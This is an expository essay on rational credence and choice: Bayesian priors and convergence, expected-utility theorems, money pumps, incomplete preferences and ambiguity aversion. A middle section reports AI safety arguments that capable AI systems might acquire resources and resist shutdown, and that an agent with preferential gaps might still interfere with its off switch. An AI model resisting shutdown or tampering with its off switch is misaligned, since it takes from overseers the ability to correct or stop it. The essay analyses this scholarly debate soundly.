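She could avoid this by giving some credence in advance to a change in the script's reliability. She might also treat the order as irrelevant only among servers of the same type, a weaker condition that de Finetti called partial exchangeability. Either choice depends on what she knows about servers, and the coherence axioms don't determine it. Exchangeability also doesn't guarantee learning. An agent certain that the chance is exactly 1/2 has exchangeable credences but never changes its prediction.

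### When does shared evidence end a disagreement?

If the script keeps working 80% of the time, the engineers' predictions come together.

| Successes and trials | Uniform prior | Beta(50, 50) prior |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.750 | 0.527 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.794 | 0.650 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 0.799 | 0.773 |
| 8,000 of 10,000 | 0.800 | 0.797 |

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. Suppose two agents conditionalize on the same growing series of observations, and they give zero credence to exactly the same propositions about the whole infinite series. Each must then be certain that their predictions about all future observations will become arbitrarily close. Roughly, this is because the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the observations so far approaches a fixed positive number. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, they must be giving nearly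 the same probability to each new observation.

The condition about zero credences is essential. The engineers meet it, but someone who is certain that the script's chance of success is exactly 1/2 gives zero credence to a long-run success rate of 80% and will never come to agree with them. The theorem also requires the agents' credences to be countably additive, meaning that the sum rule holds for infinite lists of possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this assumption is controversial, and that the theorem shows only that the agents are certain they will converge, not that they will.

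Even when the agents do converge, the theorem doesn't limit how long that takes. After 8,000 successes in 10,000 trials, an engineer who started with a prior of Beta(1,000,000, 1,000,000) would still predict success with a probability of only about 0.501. However many trials we choose, some prior that satisfies the theorem's condition would leave the engineer's prediction almost unchanged. Disagreement after a finite amount of shared evidence therefore doesn't show that either agent has violated an axiom.

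Two agents can also agree about what they will observe but disagree about its cause. Suppose the engineer and her colleague, who reverses the alert's likelihoods, check the alert on one server thousands of times, and it fires 90% of the time. The engineer becomes almost certain that the server is faulty, and the colleague becomes almost certain that it is healthy. Yet both give the alert a probability of about 0.9 of firing on the next check. They satisfy Blackwell and Dubins's condition for propositions about alerts but not for those about faults. Someone would have to inspect the server to settle their dispute.

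### Should rationality require more than coherence?

Subjective Bayesians don't want a stricter rule because people come to a question with different background opinions, and it would be wrong to require everyone to adopt the same view at once. They think it is enough that people should expect to move closer together as they share evidence. Some also compare Bayesian theory to deductive logic, which doesn't specify what premises to start from. On this view, the principles of indifference, entropy and simplicity are assumptions about a particular subject, and people should defend them as such.

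Objective Bayesians answer that we do criticize people's starting points. The detective who suspects the gardener for no reason has made a mistake, but she hasn't broken any of the subjective Bayesian's rules. Objective Bayesians don't have to claim that only one prior is ever acceptable. *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Williamson and Landes, 2013) describes a view that requires credences to be probabilities, to match the agent's evidence about physical probabilities, and otherwise to be "sufficiently" even between the basic possibilities.

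An objective Bayesian would judge the second engineer's prior by where it came from. If she had seen a hundred similar scripts and about half of them worked, her prior reflects evidence that the first engineer lacks, and they could resolve their disagreement by sharing it. If she had no such evidence, the objective Bayesian could criticize her for being too confident that the chance was near 1/2. A subjective Bayesian would accept the prior in both cases.

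A third group of Bayesians would judge a prior by the beliefs it could lead to. One version requires that, whenever possible, enough evidence would lead the agent to the truth, whichever hypothesis is true. This rules out the agent that is certain the chance is 1/2, but it allows both engineers' priors, and so both 0.75 and 0.53.

The objective Bayesians seem right that some coherent priors are unreasonable. Their proposed axioms are less successful at identifying a good one, because an agent must first choose how to describe the possibilities, such as by length or volume, by individual ravens or totals, or in one programming language or another. That choice requires knowledge of the subject. So if a learned agent, whose starting assumptions come largely from its training data, predicts 0.53 in a test after eight successes in ten, the prediction is not an error in itself. The tester could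 call it an error only if the question specified the prior or there was independent evidence about how often such scripts work.

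## Must a rational agent maximise expected utility?

The engineer restarted her server after the alert because restarting had the higher expected utility. The arguments about credences don't require her to decide this way. She could have sensible credences, update them correctly and then pick whichever act has the best possible outcome, however unlikely. The case for maximising expected utility rests on separate axioms about preferences. AI safety researchers have used these axioms to predict how capable AI systems will behave, but those predictions need premises beyond the theorems.

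### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms ranks those lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The axioms refer to mixtures of lotteries, which are themselves lotteries, such as a 30% chance of playing one lottery and a 70% chance of playing another.

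- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers any mixture of X and Z to the same mixture with Y in place of X.

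The proof assigns a number to each outcome. The engineer's best outcome is no harm, her worst is lost data, and a short outage is in between. Suppose a lottery gives no harm with probability p and lost data otherwise. Independence implies that she prefers a higher p to a lower one. When p is close to 1, she prefers the lottery to a guaranteed outage, and when it is close to 0, she prefers the outage. Completeness means she can make this comparison at every p, and transitivity means her preference switches only once as p rises. At the switching point she must be indifferent. If she strictly preferred either option there, continuity implies that a small enough change in p would not change her preference, so the switch would be somewhere else.

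Suppose the switch is at p = 0.75. An outage then has utility 0.75 on a scale where no harm has utility 1 and lost data has utility 0.

Now take a lottery with equal chances of an outage and no harm. The axioms let us replace the outage with the 0.75 lottery, which she values equally. The result gives no harm with probability 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875, and lost data otherwise. The same replacement turns any lottery with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ into one that gives the best outcome with probability

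p₁u(x₁) + ... + pₙu(xₙ).

This sum is the lottery's expected utility. The engineer prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so by transitivity she ranks all lotteries by their expected utility. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

The scale is a matter of convention. The utilities used earlier, 0, −10 and −40, describe the same preferences, because −10 is also three quarters of the way from the worst to the best. But the axioms exclude some preferences. An engineer who would choose an outage over any risk of lost data, however small, violates continuity. Critics of independence object to how it treats risk.

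### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have stated probabilities, but nobody tells the engineer the probability that her server is faulty. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published axioms for preferences between acts whose results depend on unknown facts. He derived both a probability function and a utility function from these preferences.

The probabilities come from choices between bets with the same prize. Suppose the engineer can choose between a bet that pays $100 if the server is faulty and one that pays $100 if a spinner with ten segments stops on a marked one. She doesn't care which segments are marked, so she treats the segments as equally likely. If she is indifferent between the bets when two segments are marked, her credence in a fault is 0.2. Savage's axioms guarantee that she can divide the possibilities finely enough to fix every credence this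 way. An observer can then find her utilities as before.

This method assumes that the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the server is faulty. Suppose $100 has a utility of 2 for her if there is a fault, because she would have to pay for repairs, and 1 if there is not. If her credence in a fault is 0.2, the bet on the server is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to her. A spinner that wins with probability s is worth s × (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.2s. She is indifferent when s is 1/3, so an observer who relied on Savage's method would wrongly infer that her credence is 1/3.

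### The argument about capable AI

In papers from 2007 and 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an agent whose choices don't maximise expected utility is vulnerable to losing resources for no benefit. Yudkowsky developed the idea in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where he argues that such an agent will do worse by its own standards.

One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument is that agents that don't maximise expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies, and sufficiently advanced AI systems won't choose them, so these systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility. Many who make this argument add that such systems are likely to acquire resources and resist being shut down, which is why the argument matters to AI safety.

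Adam Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) examines this reasoning. According to a summary by Riley Harris, predicting an AI system's behaviour this way requires three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what an expected utility maximiser will do. Bales rejects all three. The first is easy to doubt, because an agent may never meet anyone able to exploit it, or preventing the loss may take more resources than it would save. Most of the debate has been about the second claim.

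### The money pump

The best case for that claim is an agent whose preferences run in a circle. Suppose a purchasing program prefers storage provider A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to switch to a provider it prefers. It has a contract with C. A trader offers to switch it to B, then to A, then back to C, for $1 each time. The program accepts each offer and ends up with C again, having lost $3. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

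Looking ahead would protect the program from this particular pump. If it is told all three offers in advance, it can predict that moving from B to A will lead it to C. Since it prefers B to C, it stops at B after paying $1. More elaborate pumps are meant to work even against agents that are told which offers are coming.

Cycles are only one way to violate transitivity. Suppose the program prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. A trader who deals with it one offer at a time can charge it $1 to move from C to B and another $1 to move from B to A, then pay it $0.50 to go back to C, which leaves it where it started but $1.50 poorer. The case for transitivity is therefore fairly strong when the agent can compare all its options, but completeness is much harder to establish.

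### What the theorems leave out

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT), in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), objects that no theorem supports the first premise of the argument about AI. AI safety writers use "coherence theorem" for a proof that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies. Thornley goes through the usual candidates:

- The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms to expected utility but don't mention exploitation.
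- Dutch book theorems concern exploitation but constrain only credences, so an agent can satisfy them and still have preferences that violate the axioms.
- Cox's theorem concerns neither exploitation nor preferences.

The complete class theorem comes closer. It concerns policies, which specify an act for each possible observation. Roughly, a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability function that gives every state a positive probability. Suppose a fault is in either the disk or the memory. Replacing the right part has a utility of 20, replacing the wrong one −10, and waiting 0. Neither replacement is better than waiting in both cases, but tossing a coin between them has an average utility of 5 in both. Waiting is therefore dominated, and no probability of a disk fault makes it the best choice. This calculation takes the utility of every result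 as given. As Thornley points out, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive, so it can't show that they must be.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the title of Thornley's post plainly wrong, because these are real theorems about agents that are consistent in some sense. The dispute is mostly about words, since Thornley accepts the theorems and denies only that they imply the premise. The premise could still be true if money pumps supplied what the theorems lack, but a money-pump argument also needs assumptions about how agents respond to offers.

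### Preferences with gaps

Completeness forbids preferential gaps, in which an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. An agent that must choose will pick one option, but it can still have a preferential gap. Thornley uses two cases to show how a gap differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. Someone who has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference if a dollar comes with the egg.

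The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness is perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, even as a requirement of rationality. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) shows that removing completeness from a close relative of Savage's axioms gives an agent a set of expected utilities instead of one. The agent then prefers one option to another only when every expected utility in the set ranks it higher.

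The standard money pump against gaps uses the egg (A), the album (B) and a slightly worse egg (A−). The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A, swaps it for B, then swaps B for A−. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with A−, which it likes less than A.

Thornley replies that the agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it keeps B when someone offers A−.

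This policy provably never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can work out its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. It prefers A to B, so the policy rules out B and leaves it with C, even though it prefers B to C. But by transitivity the agent also prefers A to C, so it would have foreseen that both later options were worse than A and kept A.

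A commenter found a case where the policy leads to a bad choice. An agent turns down X for a gamble that looks better, and the gamble turns out badly. If the agent is then offered a slightly worse version of X that is still better than what it has, it should accept, but the policy forbids this. Thornley therefore restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down X.

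Yudkowsky argued in the comments that an agent with gaps in its preferences is easy to exploit, because it has no reason to refuse a swap that helps a trader complete a money pump. This overlooks the policy, which gives the agent such a reason. Habryka asked for a realistic example of a capable and useful system with incomplete preferences. Another commenter suggested two, a system that has learned humans' incomplete preferences and a system trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. Both seem plausible enough to show that gaps needn't be a sign of stupidity.

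### Should an agent ignore what it turned down?

In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms. His argument for completeness relies on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. By this principle, an agent with B may rationally swap it for A−, because A is no longer available. But giving up A for B and then B for A− is irrational as a whole. Gustafsson assumes that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice, so the mistake must be giving up A. From this he derives a general requirement to avoid such situations, and uses it to build a pump that forces an agent with gaps in its preferences into a loss.

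The principle is attractive, since people often make mistakes by dwelling on options they no longer have. But the agent in Thornley's example doesn't have to think that the lost egg makes the album more valuable. Its preferences permit either choice, and it uses its memory of A to avoid a loss. Thornley adds that a prediction about AI, unlike a claim about rationality, needs the premise that advanced systems will in fact ignore their past options. Gustafsson doesn't try to establish this. His money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

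The policy does require the agent to remember what it turned down, so a purchasing program that deleted its records after each trade couldn't follow it.

### Do agents gain by filling the gaps?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to remove them. In their example, two friends share a pizza and change the topping only if both prefer the new one. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings.

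Suppose that on 20% of evenings the friends have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on 80% they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. One friend vetoes the first swap and the other vetoes the second. They could agree to accept every swap to anchovy and a random quarter of the swaps to pepperoni. They would still have anchovy on 20% + 60% = 80% of evenings, but on the other 20% they would have pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because the agent benefits from committing to more complete ones. They call the argument a sketch and acknowledge that it may fail if the friends have different beliefs about which swaps are coming.

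Thornley replies that the loss comes from the veto rule. Under a rule he calls Caprice, an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by every ranking and better by at least one. If the friends have mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then for pepperoni, they can't keep the mushroom under this rule, because both like pepperoni better than mushroom. They make the first swap and may then stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, so the gap between anchovy and pepperoni remains.

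Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know what offers are coming. Suppose an agent can keep A or move to B, and moving to B gives it a 50% chance of later swapping to A+, a slightly better version of A. Keeping A then seems like a mistake, because moving can lead to something better and never to anything the agent likes less. However, the principle behind this judgement can lead to a cycle when each option's result depends on a coin toss and the agent has a gap between every version of A and every version of B.

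| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B |
| 2 | B− | A+ |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | A− | B+ |

The agent prefers option 1's outcome to option 2's if the coin lands heads, and has a preferential gap between their outcomes if it lands tails. Option 2 has the same kind of advantage over option 3, option 3 over option 4, and option 4 over option 1. An agent that followed the principle would therefore prefer each option to the next and option 4 to option 1. These preferences are cyclic, so Thornley is right to reject the principle.

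Agents with gaps in their preferences still face some constraints. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, then adds a dollar to the first box. However the coin lands, the agent has a gap between the contents of the two boxes. But the first box offers the same chances of the egg and the album as the second, plus a dollar. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) argues that the agent must therefore prefer the first box. This seems reasonable, and the agent can do so without deciding whether it prefers the egg or the album.

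The most general reply to Wentworth and Lorell is *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023). Petersen proposes a rule under which an agent considers the plans acceptable now and rules out any that another of them dominated earlier. He proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The agent's preferences needn't be complete or even fully transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference.

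A remaining worry is that such an agent will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, because each choice commits it further. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't acquired a preference for hay. For agents that discover new options along the way, he proves a limit on how many gaps in their preferences can close. If the agent can compare options only within separate groups, its choice remains arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups.

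Petersen's theorem shows that an agent can avoid exploitation without completing its preferences. Wentworth thinks this doesn't address what matters in the application that interests him most, where Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being switched off. A system might start with a gap between plans in which someone presses its off switch and plans in which nobody does, but still interfere with the switch once it picks a plan and pursues it single-mindedly. Whether an agent with incomplete preferences would leave its off switch alone depends on which gaps it has and how it acts after choosing a plan.

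### Does every agent maximise something?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has raised another difficulty, which is that any agent's behaviour maximises some utility function. For any agent, we can define a function that gives 1 to every complete history of the world in which the agent does what it would actually do in each situation, and 0 to all other histories. The agent maximises this function. Even the purchasing program that pays $3 to go in a circle maximises a function that gives 1 to histories in which it makes those trades. On this reading, the prediction that capable agents will maximise expected utility is true of every agent, so it gives no information about what they will do.

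This seems to conflict with Thornley's claim that some agents don't maximise expected utility, but the two claims concern different preferences. Thornley considers an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If the agent cares only about flavours, it is wasting money and has a reason to change. If it cares about the sequence of trades, it may be getting what it wants. We therefore can't predict whether the agent will stop trading unless we know what its preferences are about.

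Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, presents this as a dilemma. If preferences are about the state of the world at a single moment, the axioms constrain behaviour, but many sensible agents violate them. For example, a traveller who enjoys visiting cities may pay to go from one to the next and then home again. If preferences are about whole histories, any behaviour satisfies the axioms, including the traveller's.

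The axioms have content only if we restrict the utility function before looking at the behaviour we want to explain. We might assume that the purchasing program values only its money and the provider it ends up with. Paying $3 to return to C then counts as a clear failure. We could also require the function to be simple. A function that lists everything the program does is as long as the behaviour it describes, so it doesn't help an observer predict a new case. A function of money and final provider is much shorter and predicts choices nobody has observed yet.

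But each restriction assumes something about what the agent wants that the axioms don't support. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that utility functions can cover an agent's actions as well as their results. A trading system might value profit but refuse certain actions, however profitable. It can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms just as well as a system that values only profit, and the post argues that in theory it can be just as competitive. So an AI system that maximises expected utility won't necessarily seek resources or resist being shut down. That depends on its goals, and Bales concludes that working out what goals an AI system is likely to develop can matter more than a formal model of how it decides.

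## May a rational agent be averse to risk or to unknown probabilities?

An agent can have complete, transitive and continuous preferences and still not maximise expected utility, because its preference between two lotteries may change when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. The independence axiom forbids this. Savage's counterpart for unknown probabilities is the sure-thing principle, under which, if two acts have the same result whenever an event does not occur, the agent's preference between them may depend only on their results when it occurs.

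Suppose the engineer is choosing between two backup services that cost the same unless a disk fails. The sure-thing principle requires her to make the same choice whether that shared cost is $10 or $1,000. This seems sensible, since the shared cost gives her no reason to favour either service. But under the principle she also can't give weight to features of an act's possible results taken together, such as a guaranteed minimum. The economists Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg each found choices in which many people do give weight to such features.

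### The Allais choices

In Allais's 1953 problem, an agent draws one of 100 tickets at random. Before the draw, it chooses between lotteries A and B, and separately between C and D.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

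Most people prefer A to B, because they will probably win nothing either way and A has a much larger prize. Most also prefer D to C, because D makes them a millionaire for certain. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On tickets 1–11, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. An agent that obeys the sure-thing principle therefore prefers A to B only if it prefers C to D.

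Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million. An expected utility maximiser prefers A to B if

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, and so 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

It prefers D to C if

u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀, and so 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

These contradict each other whatever the three utilities are.

Expected utility allows ordinary risk aversion. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the utility function is concave, and the agent prefers a certain $100 to a coin toss for $0 or $200. If utility is the square root of the money, the certain $100 has a utility of 10 and the coin toss has an expected utility of about 7.1. The contradiction above holds for concave functions too, so the Allais preferences must involve a different kind of caution.

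The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two, but for different reasons. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but cares a lot about being sure of some coffee. Under expected utility theory, both must have a concave utility function, although only the drinker who can't tolerate a second cup gets less from it.

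Concave utility also accounts poorly for aversion to small bets. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if an expected utility maximiser would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 whatever its wealth, it must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, no matter how large. To refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar has to fall by at least 1/11 for every $210 of extra wealth, and at that rate even enormous gains add very little utility.

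Some defenders of expected utility describe the outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing in lottery C also means regretting a lost million, so it is a worse outcome than winning nothing in A, and the contradiction disappears. But if we can always redescribe outcomes to fit the agent's choices, the axioms rule out no choices, as with the utility functions over whole histories in the previous section. Also, if the value of D includes the comfort of having run no risk, Savage's theorem requires the agent to have preferences over gambles that give a 50% chance of that comfort, and such gambles are impossible.

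### Weighting the worst outcomes more heavily

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that the second coffee drinker can be rational, and gives such agents a separate risk function r. We first order an act's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. If Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better, the act's risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x₁) + r(P₂)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + ... + r(Pₙ)(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)).

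The agent starts with the utility it is sure to get and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting that improvement. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements get less weight than their probability.

An agent with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1 million and $5 million has the Allais preferences. It prefers lottery A, worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, to B, worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. It also prefers lottery D, worth 1, to C, worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901.

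Buchak also derives her rule from axioms. One of them restricts the idea behind the sure-thing principle to acts that give the possible events the same order from worst outcome to best. The Allais lotteries don't meet this condition, because ticket 1 pays more than tickets 12–100 in B and less in C.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's problem is about probabilities the agent doesn't know. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and each winning bet pays $100.

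| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer to bet on red rather than black, and on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet with a known chance of winning, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow".

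No single probability function fits these choices. Preferring red to black implies P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red). Adding Buchak's risk function r doesn't make the choices fit, because all four bets have the same two prizes and a more probable win can never have a lower value of r. The preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, since the two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow.

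Savage offered his axioms as maxims that people would want to follow after reflection. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, replied that many reasonable people neither follow them in such cases nor wish to, and that their behaviour is nonetheless "deliberate and orderly". Decision theorists call uncertainty about probabilities ambiguity. Experimenters have found many subjects who are not averse to it and are indifferent between the bets on red and black.

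The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more everyday case. Someone can bet on a tennis match between two players she knows are evenly matched, or on one between two players she has never heard of. Her credence that each player will win should be 1/2 in both matches, but it seems reasonable for her to bet only on the first match.

### Judging acts by the worst probability

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, replace independence with two weaker axioms and keep completeness, transitivity and continuity.

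- **Certainty-independence.** Mixing two acts with the same third act must not change the preference between them, provided that the third act has the same result whatever happens.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one.

The change is meant to let the agent value hedging. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are equally risky, since there may be no black balls or no yellow ones. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the bets, it wins with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, whatever the proportion of black to yellow. Under full independence, the agent can't value this protection, because the mixture must be as good as either bet.

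Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies their axioms if and only if there is a utility function and a set of probability functions such that the agent values each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. The agent picks the act whose lowest expected utility is highest, so the rule is called maxmin. In the urn example, suppose the set contains every probability function with P(red) = 1/3, and winning has utility 1 and losing 0. Red is then worth 1/3, and black is worth 0 because there may be no black balls. "Red or yellow" is worth 1/3 because there may be no yellow balls, and "black or yellow" is worth 2/3. The agent therefore makes the common choices.

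Maxmin can seem too pessimistic because it considers only the worst case. A milder rule takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities. With a weight of 3/4 on the lowest, black is worth 1/6 and "red or yellow" is worth 1/2. The agent still makes the common choices but avoids unknown probabilities less strongly than under maxmin.

### Broken plans and unwelcome information

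The best argument against these rules concerns sequences of choices. Suppose a maxmin agent has to choose between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", and someone offers to tell it first whether the ball is yellow. It plans to bet on "black or yellow", worth 2/3. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the agent conditionalizes every probability function in its set on "not yellow". The probability of red then ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black from 0 to 2/3. The agent now values red at 1/3 and black at 0, so it abandons its plan and bets on red. The result is the same as if it had bet on "red or yellow" at the start, which it valued at only 1/3.

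An agent that foresees this will pay to avoid evidence. If its utility is proportional to money, it would give up almost $33 to bet before anyone can tell it whether the ball is yellow. An expected utility maximiser that conditionalizes never pays to avoid evidence, because the expected utility of its plan is a sum with one part for each possible piece of evidence. Choosing the best act after each piece therefore can't lower the total.

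*Conservative Updating* (2021) notes that information can even lower the value of a maxmin agent's bet whatever the information turns out to be. Suppose the agent holds a bet that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads, so the bet is worth 1/2. An urn holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Someone tosses the coin, draws a ball, and reports either "heads and black, or tails and white" or "heads and white, or tails and black". After the first report, the probability of heads equals the proportion of black balls, and after the second it equals the proportion of white balls. Either proportion could be zero, so the maxmin agent values the bet at 0 after either report.

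Agents with the Allais preferences have a similar problem. Suppose such an agent learns before choosing that its ticket is between 1 and 11. A and C now offer a 10/11 chance of $5 million, while B and D offer a certain $1 million. If the agent considers only what it can still win, it must make the same choice in both problems, although it planned to take A in one and D in the other. The agent with r(p) = p² values the gamble at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so it switches from D to C. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved a general result of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as showing that agents who don't maximise expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or care about more than the consequences still open to them.

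### Keeping to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen accepted the second possibility. Under what he called resolute choice, an agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would choose differently when considering the remaining options afresh. The resolute agent bets on black when it learns that the ball isn't yellow, because that was its plan. It has no reason to avoid free information, since it can always carry out the plan it would have followed without that information.

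The drawback is that the agent's choices depend on possibilities it knows didn't happen. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, it bets on black if a yellow ball would have won and on red if a yellow ball would have lost, even though its evidence and the available bets are the same in both cases. Critics can fairly ask why it should still bet on black, since it chose "black or yellow" for a known 2/3 chance of winning that it no longer has. A defender can answer that an agent that cares about the whole pattern of possible results shouldn't judge its acts one branch at a time. Much the same dispute arises over whether an agent with incomplete preferences may take account of options it has turned down.

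Resolute choice is easier for a program than for a person, because a designer can write the whole plan into the code. But the program must store which problem it started with, and a plan can't cover choices that nobody foresaw.

### Changing how the agent updates

Another reply is to change the set of probability functions, or the rule for updating it, to make the agent dynamically consistent, so that its preferences after seeing the evidence agree with the plans it preferred before. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) notes that maxmin preferences can be dynamically consistent only if the evidence and the set are both restricted.

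Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found such a restriction in 2003 and called it rectangularity. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) explains that the agent must be able to build its set by combining every probability it allows for the evidence with every conditional probability it allows afterwards. In the urn, the probability of "not yellow" and the probability of red given "not yellow" each range from 1/3 to 1. Combining them freely lets the probability of red be anything from 1/9 to 1, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

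The agent now keeps to its plans, but it values "black or yellow" at 0 and "red or yellow" at 1/3, so it no longer makes the choice the theory was meant to allow. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) also finds that repairing the inconsistency this way can increase the ambiguity the agent perceives. Rectangularity is more reasonable when the agent is unsure about each stage separately, for example, about whether an alert will fire and about what it would indicate.

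One could instead start from the original set and discard some of its members when evidence arrives. Under maximum likelihood updating, the agent keeps only the probability functions that made the evidence most likely. After "not yellow", it keeps the one that gives yellow a probability of zero, so red has a probability of 1/3 and black 2/3. It then sticks to its plan to bet on "black or yellow". But if the original choice was between red and black alone, it planned to bet on red and now switches to black. No rule that depends only on the evidence can preserve both plans, because after "not yellow" one requires a bet on red and the other a bet on black.

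In 2007 Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff showed how a maxmin agent can update its preferences so that it is always dynamically consistent, but the updated preferences must depend on which options it started with. As with resolute choice, the drawback is that someone who doesn't know what bets the agent first faced can't work out how it should respond to new information.

The simplest rule, conditionalizing every member of the set, has its own axiom. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) splits dynamic consistency into two parts. The first is whether the agent carries out its earlier preferences, and the second is whether those preferences could be recovered from what it would prefer after each piece of news. The rule's axiom is a limited version of the second part. Roughly, if the agent would value an act at x after learning E, then beforehand it must also value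 at x an act that pays the same as the original act if E is true and x otherwise. The agent in the urn example satisfies this condition even though it breaks its plan.

### Attitude to ambiguity and response to evidence

An agent might also be indifferent to ambiguity when it bets but let ambiguity affect how it responds to evidence. Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, models an agent with a best-guess probability function and a set of others it can't rule out. The agent chooses by expected utility, using only its best guess. When evidence arrives, it considers the functions in the set that gave that evidence the highest probability, adopts the one closest to its original guess, and then conditionalizes.

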